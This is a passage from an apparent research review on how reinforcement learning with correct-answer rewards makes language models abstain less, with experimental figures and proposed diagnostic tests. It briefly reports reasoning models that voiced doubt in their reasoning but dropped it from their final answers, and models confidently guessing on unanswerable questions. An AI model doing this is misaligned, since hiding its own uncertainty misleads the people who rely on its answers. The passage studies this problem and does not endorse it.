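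Bottman and Oblomkov cite *F-GRPO*, in which Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) examine this loss in detail. They studied a simplified policy with a separate logit for each response, and proved that the total probability of correct responses can rise while the probability of the correct responses missing from the sample falls. In a simulation with 128,000 possible responses, 10,000 of them correct, the total rose at every group size they tried. At intermediate group sizes, though, most of the probability initially on correct responses either stayed on responses that had become less likely or moved to a smaller set of favoured responses.

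Medium-sized groups are the most likely to change the policy without including any rare responses. Very small groups often contain only correct or only wrong responses, in which case they don't change the policy, and very large groups usually include the rare responses. Plyusov and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a group changes the policy without including a given rare kind of correct response. If 25% of all responses are correct and the rare kind makes up 1% of all responses, the chance is 36% with two rollouts, 82% with eight, 53% with 64 and 0.6% with 512.

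Language models showed a similar pattern on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. With eight rollouts per question instead of two, GRPO made a single sampled answer more likely to be correct but reduced the share of problems for which at least one of 256 samples was correct. Plyusov and colleagues then gave less weight to groups with many correct answers, which raised the average share of mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with eight rollouts solved at least once in 256 samples from 64.1% to 70.3%. The improvement fits their account, though it doesn't directly show which responses had lost probability.

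Training does not always reinforce the responses a model samples, either. *Rewarding the Unlikely* reports that in its experiments, the least likely correct sample in a group almost never became more likely. Abstentions are at a further disadvantage because, unlike those correct samples, they get no credit from a binary reward.

However, an unsampled abstention does not always lose probability. Suppose the model gives the right year for the treaty 25% of the time, spreads almost all the rest evenly over 15 wrong years, and hardly ever abstains. A typical group contains two correct answers, each with an advantage of +1.73, and six wrong ones, each with −0.58. Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, GRPO does not change an unsampled response's logit in the simplified policy. The response's probability changes only because the other logits move. Weighted by the probability of each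 answer's year, the advantages add up to 0.87 for the correct answers and −0.17 for the wrong ones. The gain is larger than the loss, so in this case every unsampled response, including "I don't know", becomes less likely.

If the model instead gave one particular wrong year almost 75% of the time, the weighted loss would be 2.60. The update would then take more probability from wrong answers than it adds to the right year, and abstaining would become slightly more likely. Abstaining therefore loses the most probability where the model's errors are scattered, as they probably are when it guesses at dates and names. If the model initially abstained on this question 0.03% of the time, about 90% of groups of eight answers would change the policy without containing an abstention.

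### Abstention before and after reasoning training

If these mechanisms are right, abstention should fall when a model is trained by RL with a reward for correct answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of this. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. The unanswerable questions may lack essential information, rest on a false premise, have no known answer, depend on personal opinion, leave the user's intention unclear, or concern events too recent for the model to know about. For example, one question is how much of a drug to give a dog, when the dose is stated per kilogram but the dog's weight is missing. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues made unanswerable mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in existing problems.

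They count any response that avoids a definite answer as an abstention, including one that expresses uncertainty or points out missing information. A language model classified the responses and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. Their main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to reason like DeepSeek R1, and the other was s1.1, based on Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention recall was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and it fell even on mathematics and science questions, the subjects that reasoning training targets. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem. Sometimes they expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out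 of their final answers.

This comparison is weaker evidence about RL than it looks, because both reasoning models were trained on examples of reasoning written by other models and did not go through RL themselves. They may have picked up those models' tendency to always answer, but that is a different mechanism from the one described above.

Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, a series of open models with a checkpoint saved after each stage of training. Supervised training, followed by training on preference data, which record which of two responses is better, mostly improved recall. The exception was questions with missing context, where supervised training sharply reduced it. Recall fell after the final stage, which used PPO with a verifiable reward on mathematics and instruction-following tasks. Kirichenko and colleagues found consistent results for the 70-billion-parameter version. The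 Tülu comparison isolates the RL stage, so it supports the prediction, but it cannot separate the direct push from spillover. Song and colleagues (2025), whose work Bottman and Oblomkov summarise, also found that RL lowered refusal rates on unanswerable mathematics problems.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary counterparts. The prompt warned the models that information might be missing and told them to abstain if it was. Overall, the ordinary models did better on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, mainly because of four of the six pairs. The reasoning models did worse on unanswerable questions. They typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning anyway.

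Tsvilodub and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to reasoning training, but the paired models can also differ in other parts of their training. They also found that every reasoning model abstained less reliably than people did. But the 83 people had an easier task, because the experimenters showed them examples and asked them directly whether each question was answerable.

### How often frontier models abstain now

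In 2025, many leading models hardly ever abstained, even when the prompt specified large penalties for errors. Since then, different developers' models have diverged in how often they abstain. The clearest evidence comes from *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis that measures both factual recall and abstention. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, medicine and software. Its net score gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for an abstention, like a ternary reward with an answering threshold of 50%.

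The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct. A model with a hallucination rate of 88% may therefore answer more than half of all questions correctly. The table shows the published figures converted into shares of all questions. Its last column includes partial answers, which the published figures don't always separate from abstentions.

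| Model and date of figures | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 53% | 41% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5, September 2026 | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, version 1.1 of the benchmark | 68% | 22% | 10% |
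| Gemini 4 Carbon, version 1.1 of the benchmark | 59% | 5% | 37% |

The 2025 figures come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and those for GPT-5.5 from Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato*. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the September figures. The last two rows use Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which appeared in October 2026 and dropped questions that had become too easy, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. (Rounding takes the last row to 101%.)

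Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 fit the pattern expected from the mechanisms above. They had more knowledge than earlier models, but nearly always guessed when they lacked the answer. Claude 4.1 Opus was an exception in 2025, when it declined or only partly answered about a third of the questions. Google's newer models have moved furthest from the old pattern. When Gemini 4 Carbon failed to give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one 11% of the time, and Gemini 4 Argon did so 4% of the time. The hallucination rate of xAI's models also fell, from 64% for Grok 4 in 2025 to 17% for a version of Grok 4.20 that Artificial Analysis tested in 2026.

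OpenAI's models have probably changed too. In September, GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, 44, on the original questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. It was not among the three most accurate entries, the lowest of which scored 65%. These figures imply a hallucination rate below about two-thirds, compared with 86% for GPT-5.5.

By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 answered more often when unsure than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5's hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Opus 5 attempted 87.8% of the questions, and Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4%.

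Anthropic's own tests show the same pattern. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document describing the model's testing and behaviour, reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions when it has no access to outside sources. It gives more correct answers but also more wrong ones, and its net accuracy is slightly lower. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the earlier model answered 60.1% of a set of hard factual questions correctly and was unsure on 12.9%. It got the remaining 27% wrong, about twice the share on which it was unsure.

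A frontier model can therefore abstain often and still be highly accurate, although the benchmark results do not show which part of Google's training produced the abstention. The results also do not give the starting abstention rate for a new RL run. The 37% for Gemini 4 Carbon is an average over factual questions, and the model might abstain far less often on a mathematics problem with a missing condition. A developer has to measure the starting rate by sampling the checkpoint on the questions and with the prompt that RL will use.

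## Experiments in which a rare abstention stayed rare

Jha and colleagues measured both starting rates used above on the same small model, Granite-3.3-2B, which abstained at a rate of 0.03% on mathematics problems and 6.6% on multiple-choice medical questions. After RL with ternary rewards, the model abstained on up to 100% of the medical questions but on none of the mathematics problems. They attribute the mathematics result to insufficient exploration, because the model said "I don't know" too rarely on those problems for RL to reinforce it. That is plausible, but their figures also fit an incentive failure.

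### The same model on two kinds of question

The medical questions were multiple-choice entrance-exam questions from MedMCQA. The mathematics problems were hard, open-ended problems from Hendrycks MATH. Both prompts told the model to answer only if it was certain. To abstain on MedMCQA, the model only had to choose the letter of the added "I Don't Know" option. On MATH, it had to write "I Don't Know" where it would normally write a number or a formula. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two starting abstention rates.

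Jha and colleagues trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B using GRPO with eight rollouts per question. Each run used about 8,000 questions and lasted up to 500 steps, or about 24 hours. The table shows the MedMCQA results for the models that went straight to RL. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of questions the model got right among those it did not decline.

| Model | r_abs | Answering threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
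|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-2B | before RL | – | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% | 48% |
| | −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 50% |
| | 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% | 71% |
| | 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Qwen3-4B | before RL | – | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% | 71% |
| | −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% | 64% |
| | 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% | 67% |
| | 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% | 82% |

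The table leaves out the runs at −0.5, which are the incentive failures described earlier.

Before RL, 48% of Granite's answers were correct, just below the 50% threshold at r_abs = 0. A model with that accuracy would get more reward by always abstaining if it couldn't tell which questions it would get right. Granite came close to always abstaining, but 71% of its few remaining answers were correct, so it had probably learned something about which questions to attempt. Qwen3-4B started out more accurate and kept answering most questions even at r_abs = 0.3. A starting abstention rate of about 7% was therefore high enough for GRPO to increase.

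On MATH, Jha and colleagues report only one run without a supervised phase, which used Granite with r_abs = −0.25. Before RL, the model got 46% of the problems right and 54% wrong, and abstained on 0.03%. Afterwards it got 66% right and 34% wrong, and never abstained.

### How well exploration explains the MATH result

Abstentions were scarce. The training settings imply 512 rollouts per update on each GPU, or about 256,000 over a full run of 500 updates on one GPU. At a rate of 0.03%, about 77 of these would be abstentions, scattered among thousands of problems. A single pass through 8,000 problems would produce about 19 abstentions.

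The two reported rates are hard to compare. The starting rate of 0.03%, or one abstention in about 3,300 responses, must come from a larger sample than the test set of around 100 problems that Jha and colleagues describe. If the final 0% comes from that test set, it is weak evidence about rates this low. A model that abstained 1% of the time, about 30 times the starting rate, would still have a 37% chance of never abstaining on 100 problems, so abstention could have become that much more common during training without appearing in the test.

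A more serious difficulty is that comparing 78% on MedMCQA with 0% on MATH mixes the effect of the reward with that of the starting rate. The large increases on MedMCQA came with r_abs at 0 or 0.3, and Jha and colleagues report no MATH run that went straight to RL with either value. With r_abs at −0.25, as on MATH, Granite's abstention rate on MedMCQA rose only from 6.6% to 7.0%, even though it started 220 times as high as on MATH, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 7.3% to 6.5%.

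Bottman and Oblomkov ran an experiment close to the missing comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for 100 steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for an error, and they repeated this with different values of λ. Before RL, the model abstained on 2% of the test problems, and about 70% of its answers to training problems were correct.

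| Penalty λ | Answering threshold | Equivalent r_abs | Abstained after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | −0.26 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 0.30 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 0.49 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 0.81 | at least 99% (two runs) |

The run in the first row had almost the same threshold as the MATH run and started with an abstention rate about 67 times as high, but abstention still stayed rare. The run in the last row started at the same rate as the first, yet the model ended up abstaining on every problem, including those it had solved in all eight attempts before RL. So on GSM8K, the reward determined whether abstention spread, and exploration was not the obstacle.

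These results follow the model's average accuracy more closely than its accuracy on each problem. At thresholds of 37% and 65%, the model still answered most of the problems on which its accuracy had been below the threshold, although abstaining would have earned more. This fits the spillover between questions described earlier, which would matter on MATH too.

Granite's answers on MATH earned an average of 0.46 − 0.54 = −0.08 before RL and 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 afterwards, while an abstention earned −0.25. Throughout training, abstaining on every problem would therefore have earned less than answering every problem, and abstention could raise the reward only if the model abstained mainly on problems it was likely to get wrong. The trained model could have gained at most 0.34 × 0.75 = 0.255 per problem, by replacing every wrong answer with an abstention. If it had a 66% chance of answering each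 problem correctly, it would have gained nothing by abstaining. Jha and colleagues do not report accuracy on individual problems, so the size of the incentive is unknown.

### Adding abstentions before RL

Jha and colleagues also tried two kinds of supervised training before RL. In the random variant, they replaced 30% of the correct answers in the training examples with "I don't know", regardless of how difficult the questions were. In the other, based on an earlier method called R-Tuning, they used "I don't know" as the answer to the questions the original model had got wrong.

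On MedMCQA, the random variant behaved much as the incentive account predicts. Granite abstained about 30% of the time after the supervised phase. RL reduced this to 3% with r_abs at −0.5 and to 21% at −0.25, but increased it to 38% at −0.2 and 73% at 0. Once abstention was common, RL could raise or lower it. At r_abs = 0, the model reached a similar rate, 78%, without the supervised phase, so raising the starting rate from 6.6% made little difference to the final rate. It probably made the abstentions less selective, though, since only 48% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 71% without the supervised phase.

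R-Tuning gave a stranger result on MedMCQA. Granite abstained on about 60% of questions after the supervised phase, but on only 4% to 8% after RL, at every abstention reward from −0.5 to 0.1. At 0.1, its answers received an average reward of about −0.03, so abstaining would have been better, and RL had started with many abstentions to reinforce. Jha and colleagues suggest that the model could not recover from abstaining too much after supervised training, but that does not explain why it hardly abstained after RL.

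On MATH, abstention in the R-Tuning runs rose with r_abs, from 5.4% at −0.95 to 44.4% at −0.5, 81.2% at −0.25 and 98.2% at 0.25. The run at −0.25 had the same reward as the one that went straight to RL, but ended with 81% abstention instead of 0%. This is the best evidence in the paper that the model's starting point affected the outcome.

The R-Tuning model earned less reward than the model that went straight to RL and never abstained, so its results don't show that RL had missed a better policy. The R-Tuning model got 8.6% of the problems right and 10.1% wrong, for an average reward of about −0.22, while the model that never abstained earned 0.32. Jha and colleagues trained the random variant on MATH with r_abs at −0.5. It got 35% right, got 26% wrong and abstained on 39%, which would earn about −0.01 with r_abs at −0.25. It gave 8 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the model that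 went straight to RL, but also 31 points fewer correct ones.

Supervised training had also made the R-Tuning model worse at mathematics. With r_abs at −0.95, it answered nearly 95% of the problems but got only 25% right, compared with 46% before any training. A model whose answers are right 27% of the time earns an average of −0.47 by answering, so it does better by abstaining when r_abs is −0.25. Supervised training therefore changed both the incentive to abstain and the starting rate of abstention, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

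Some of the abstentions came very late in the response. One model was asked for the maximum of an algebraic expression. It gave a complete argument and a final answer of 3/8, then wrote that it was unsure of its reasoning and replaced the answer with "I Don't Know". The right answer was 1/2, so the change earned a higher reward. A model that has always stopped after its final answer would rarely add this step by chance.

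### Training on problems that have no answer

The incentive is clearer when a question has no correct answer. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, built a dataset of such questions, Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). They started with about 40,000 competition problems and asked OpenAI's o3-mini to make them unsolvable. It could remove a necessary condition, make a condition vague or unrealistic, ask about something the problem never mentioned, or delete the question itself. In one example from its instructions, the donation for a sponsored race doubles with each kilometre, but the edited problem omits the length of the race.

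Two of the researchers checked 300 of the edited problems and judged about 87% of them correctly modified. So some of the training problems labelled unanswerable probably had answers. The test set contained 246 problems that people had verified.

They trained four models with PPO, replacing 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem or "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 for everything else. In every prompt, they instructed the model to give that exact reply if it did not know the answer. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 1,024 problems per step and one rollout per problem.

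The table shows how often the models abstained after ordinary RL and after RL with 10% unanswerable problems. UMWP contains unanswerable word problems written or checked by people, and SelfAware contains factual questions without a known answer.

| Model | SUM test | UMWP | SelfAware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
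| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |

Ordinary RL had lowered the abstention rates; for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on UMWP, for example, the rate fell from 30% to 8%. Adding unanswerable problems more than reversed this in the three larger models, usually at a cost of no more than five points of accuracy on answerable problems. The largest loss was 10 points, on a competition set of only 40 problems. (The SelfAware results are weaker evidence of good judgment, because the test included only unanswerable factual questions. A model that declined every factual question would score 100%.)

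Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is the exception. Although it was the smallest model, it could probably recognise unanswerable problems. With a mixture containing 30% unanswerable problems, its average abstention rate on the three test sets reached about 90%, while its accuracy on answerable problems stayed near its best level of about 49%. A model that could not tell the two kinds of problem apart would have lost far more accuracy.

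Rare sampling fits the results better. All four models began with average abstention rates between 0% and 20% on the three test sets, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model's rate varied widely by subject. Even after ordinary RL, it abstained on 16% of the factual questions and almost none of the mathematics problems. A run with 10% unanswerable problems gave it about 20,500 attempts at them, compared with about 61,400 at 30%. If it abstained on one in a thousand, those attempts would include about 20 and 61 abstentions. Song and colleagues also report that abstention rose steeply once the mixture contained enough unanswerable problems, as one would expect if a rare behaviour had become common enough to reinforce.

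The 10% mixture seems to have affected abstention on mathematics problems as well. Compared with ordinary RL, it raised the log-odds of abstaining by about 1.0 on SelfAware and by at least about 2 on UMWP. The abstention rate on UMWP rose only slightly because it had started so close to zero. With more training steps, it might have risen sharply there too.

Changing the mixture also changes how strongly the answerable problems discourage abstaining. Suppose a model gets half of the answerable problems right and cannot yet tell them from unanswerable ones. Compared with answering, abstaining raises its expected reward by 1 on an unanswerable problem and lowers it by 0.5 on an answerable one. The average effect is 0.1 − 0.45 = −0.35 with 10% unanswerable problems, −0.05 with 30%, and +0.25 with 50%. The three larger models overcame this average loss at 10%, presumably because they soon learned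 to distinguish the two kinds of problem. The smallest may have needed the answerable problems to discourage abstaining less, as well as the additional abstentions.

This run is more likely than the one on MATH to be an exploration failure, because abstaining earned the full reward on every problem labelled unanswerable. Training for 600 steps with the 10% mixture would provide as many unanswerable problems as 200 steps with 30%. If abstention still did not rise, interference from answerable problems would be the more likely explanation. A supervised cold start can also address a low starting rate, and *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses one before GRPO training on SUM.

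### Starting near zero without staying there

Some models have learned to abstain even though their measured abstention rate started at zero. *To Answer or to Abstain* trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. After supervised training on 5,000 successful searches, the model abstained on 0.0% of test questions. RL with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.2 for an abstention and 0 for an error raised the abstention rate to 23.9%, and the share of the model's answers that were correct rose from 53% to 65%.

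The measured rate was zero only to the nearest tenth of a percent, and the training was unusually favourable to rare behaviour. It drew 16 rollouts per question, about 400,000 in all, used no KL anchor, and kept the policy's randomness above a fixed level. Even so, the result shows that an abstention rate reported as 0.0% can rise.

Starting from the same supervised model, RL with a binary reward on a mixture with 30% unanswerable questions gave an abstention rate of only 1.8%. Without the supervised phase, the same mixture gave 52.2%. Training on successful searches therefore greatly reduced abstention after RL, perhaps by removing the model's habit of abstaining. But it also made the model better at searching, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting abstention rate. The tests used ordinary benchmark questions, so the 1.8% does not measure how often the model abstained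 on unanswerable ones.

*Mem-π* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, though it studies a different kind of abstention. A model was trained to write hints for a separate AI agent, or to write nothing when a hint would not help. The model chose by producing one of two new tokens, and its reward depended mainly on whether the agent completed its task. When the two tokens started out about equally likely, the abstention rate on WebArena, a test of web navigation, settled at 34% within about 100 steps. With a standard initialisation, the probability of the abstention token started near zero, and the abstention rate climbed slowly to only about 21%.

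In this comparison, Wang and colleagues changed the initial token embeddings, which changed the starting rate of abstention. The task and reward were apparently the same. Their method also includes one abstention in every group of four rollouts. If they did this in both runs, the lower starting rate slowed learning even though every group contained an abstention. That would agree with the earlier analysis, in which small updates to a rare behaviour remain a problem even without sampling noise.

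### Starting and final rates compared

The table lists the runs for which both rates are available. Wei and colleagues' figures come from the model that answered using retrieved documents.

| Study and model | Questions | Answering threshold | Accuracy when answering, before RL | Abstained before RL | Abstained after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues, Granite-3.3-2B | MATH | 37.5% | 46% | 0.03% | 0% |
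| Jha and colleagues, Granite-3.3-2B | MedMCQA | 37.5% | 48% | 6.6% | 7% |
| Jha and colleagues, Granite-3.3-2B | MedMCQA | 50% | 48% | 6.6% | 78% |
| Bottman and Oblomkov, Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 37% | 70% | 2% | 1–3% |
| Bottman and Oblomkov, Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 90% | 70% | 2% | at least 99% |
| *To Answer or to Abstain*, Qwen2.5-7B | Wikipedia search | 20% | 53% | 0.0% | 24% |
| *To Answer or to Abstain*, Qwen2.5-7B | Wikipedia search | 80% | 53% | 0.0% | 44% |
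| Wei and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model | Retrieved documents | 50% | 53% | about 8% | about 24% |
| Song and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 10% mixture | Unanswerable | – | 0% | 0–20% | 13% |
| Song and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 30% mixture | Unanswerable | – | 0% | 0–20% | about 90% |
| Wang and colleagues, standard start | WebArena hints | – | – | near 0% | about 21% |
| Wang and colleagues, balanced start | WebArena hints | – | – | about 50% | 34% |

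Abstention usually became common when the threshold was above the model's average accuracy before RL, though it reached only 6% in the GSM8K run with a threshold of 75%. When the threshold was below the model's average accuracy, abstention stayed rare on GSM8K but rose to about 24% in two of the other studies, whose models must have learned to abstain selectively. Average accuracy therefore does not determine whether a model will learn to abstain.

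The clearest sign of an exploration failure would be a run in which abstention stayed rare even though the threshold was well above the model's average accuracy. In the MATH run, abstention was very rare at the start, but the threshold was not that high. *To Answer or to Abstain* reports two runs that had both a very low starting rate and a high threshold. An abstention earned 0.6 in one and 0.8 in the other, and the abstention rate rose to 42% and 44%, respectively. Both runs had the same favourable training conditions as the run in which an abstention earned 0.2.

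### Tests that would identify an exploration failure

A developer can begin by sampling many responses to each training question from the starting model, excluding the abstentions, and comparing the share of correct answers with the answering threshold. *TIAR* (2026), which proposes a way to adjust the reward for abstaining, calculates the same share from the rollouts in each GRPO group. If few questions fall below the threshold, the model has little to gain by abstaining, so a low final abstention rate is expected.

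Eight rollouts are too few to tell reliably whether the model's accuracy on a question is below the threshold. With a threshold of 37.5%, a question that the model gets right half the time would appear to fall below it 14% of the time, compared with less than 2% of the time with 64 rollouts. The developer also needs to repeat the measurement during training, because the model improves. In the GSM8K run with a threshold of 75%, abstaining initially earned a higher average reward than answering, but accuracy on the training problems passed 75% within 40 steps. Answering then earned the higher average reward, and the final model still answered 94% of the test problems. Accuracy rose by a similar amount in runs with almost no abstentions, so the improvement did not come merely from skipping hard problems.

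More direct evidence comes from recording how many abstentions were sampled in each training batch, on which questions, and with what advantages. If exploration failed, there would be very few abstentions on questions where abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering. If there were many abstentions and most had negative advantages, the reward would be the problem. If many had positive advantages but abstention still stayed rare, the cause could be clipping, the KL anchor, the learning rate or interference from other questions.

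A count of abstentions before training must use the same definition of abstention as the reward. Song and colleagues gave credit for abstaining only when the final answer was exactly "I don't know.", so a model that wrote "not enough information" received no reward. A broader definition could make the starting rate look higher than the rate that RL can reinforce. The count also needs a large sample, because at a rate of 0.03%, it takes about 100,000 rollouts to find 30 abstentions.

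A developer can test whether the incentive to abstain was too weak by keeping the same starting model and raising r_abs, the reward for abstaining, until abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering on almost every question. If abstention then quickly becomes common, as it did on GSM8K, the model was already sampling it often enough to learn it. If abstention stays rare over a long run, rare sampling becomes the likelier explanation. The developer could even set r_abs to 1, the reward for a correct answer. A model that learned to abstain on almost every question would be useless, but the developer could stop the run as soon as abstention began to rise.

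The remaining test is to add abstentions through supervised training and then run RL with the original reward. If RL keeps abstentions on questions below the threshold and removes them elsewhere, the reward was adequate and the original model had sampled them too rarely. If RL removes them everywhere, the incentive was too weak or other questions interfered. The test works only if the supervised training leaves accuracy roughly intact, and it did not in the R-Tuning runs on MATH.

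Four runs of Granite on MATH, with and without added abstentions at r_abs = −0.25 and 0.5, could separate the two explanations. The higher value sets the threshold at 75%, above the 66% accuracy the model reached after RL. If the original failure was due only to exploration, the model with added abstentions should keep the well-placed ones at −0.25, while the model without them should still answer nearly everything at both values. If the failure was due only to the incentive, abstention should rise in both runs at 0.5, and RL should remove the added abstentions at −0.25.

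## The same obstacle with other rarely used behaviours

If a model can fail to learn to abstain because it rarely does so during training, it should also have trouble learning other useful behaviours that it rarely shows. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and puzzles, where a behaviour earns a reward only if it leads to a correct answer.

### Backtracking in a number game

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, a game of combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores and received the same RL training, 250 steps of PPO with four rollouts per problem. Qwen ended at about 60% correct and Llama at about 30%.

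Another language model counted four behaviours in the responses: checking a result, backtracking (abandoning an approach that isn't working), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before RL, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. Qwen's score began to climb around step 30, as checking and backtracking became more common, while Llama did little of either throughout training. Even the larger Llama-3.1-70B rarely backtracked before RL.

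Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so Gandhi and colleagues also changed how Llama behaved before RL. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write Countdown solutions that showed particular behaviours, and trained Llama on 1,000 of them. In a separate experiment, they continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text. The table shows how each version did after RL.

| Llama's training before RL | Result after RL |
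|---|---|
| None added | about 30% |
| Examples with empty or placeholder reasoning | about 30–35% |
| Examples with backtracking and other behaviours | matched or exceeded Qwen |
| The same kind of examples, all with wrong answers | same as with correct answers |
| Mathematical text rich in the behaviours | comparable to Qwen |
| Mathematical text with few of the behaviours | limited improvement |

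The placeholder examples were as long as the real ones, so longer responses alone did not help. Llama also did not need to see correct solutions. The examples apparently worked by making the behaviours common enough for RL to reinforce, although they may also have taught Llama to backtrack more skilfully. After Llama was trained on examples of all four behaviours, RL made backtracking and verification more common but the other two less common, so behaviours that contributed little to the reward declined even though they started out common.

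### Whether RL creates behaviours or selects them

Researchers disagree about how far RL can take a model beyond what the starting model already samples. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Suppose a test has two problems, and the starting model solves one on 20% of attempts and the other on 2%. After RL, it solves the easier problem on 80% of attempts and never solves the harder one.

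| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11% | 49% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 40% | 50% | 50% |

After RL, the model is much more reliable on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve one problem that it could previously solve with enough attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. On the AIME 2024 competition, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the RL-trained model could. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

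Lucky guesses explain little of this. Of the 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL methods reinforce solutions the base model can already find, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions can add new ones. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Increasing rollouts from 8 to 32 helped slightly, and adding a KL anchor greatly reduced pass@128. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result.

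Some later work suggests that RL can teach a model to solve problems that the base model could not. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model on programming tasks that it had never solved in repeated attempts. RL has nothing to reinforce when every reward is zero, so the paper first rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed, then switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before rising suddenly, and pass@k eventually improved by nearly 100 percentage points. RL produced these solutions only after partial credit had made it possible to sample them.

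*KARL* (a paper on search agents, not the abstention paper of the same name) reports gains from RL on longer tasks. After three rounds, the best of two attempts by the trained model scored higher than the best of 16 by the base model. This is a large improvement, but 16 attempts may be too few for the base model to catch up, since the base models that Yue and colleagues tested often needed tens or hundreds.

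*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed on all 256 attempts. After RL, the model solved some of these problems but could no longer solve some others that it had solved before, so a fall in overall pass@256 can hide real gains. But chance could account for some of the apparent gains. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 attempts without training. There is better evidence from a run that updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight rollouts. This training raised overall pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

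The broadest evidence from 2026 supports Yue and colleagues. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released RL models with the reasoning models they started from. Yang measured how well each RL model did on problems its starting model had failed eight times, then subtracted how well the starting model did on problems the RL model had failed eight times. This subtraction removes much of the effect of chance. The net gain was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, 3.5% still counted as new after Yang resampled the models or read their solutions.

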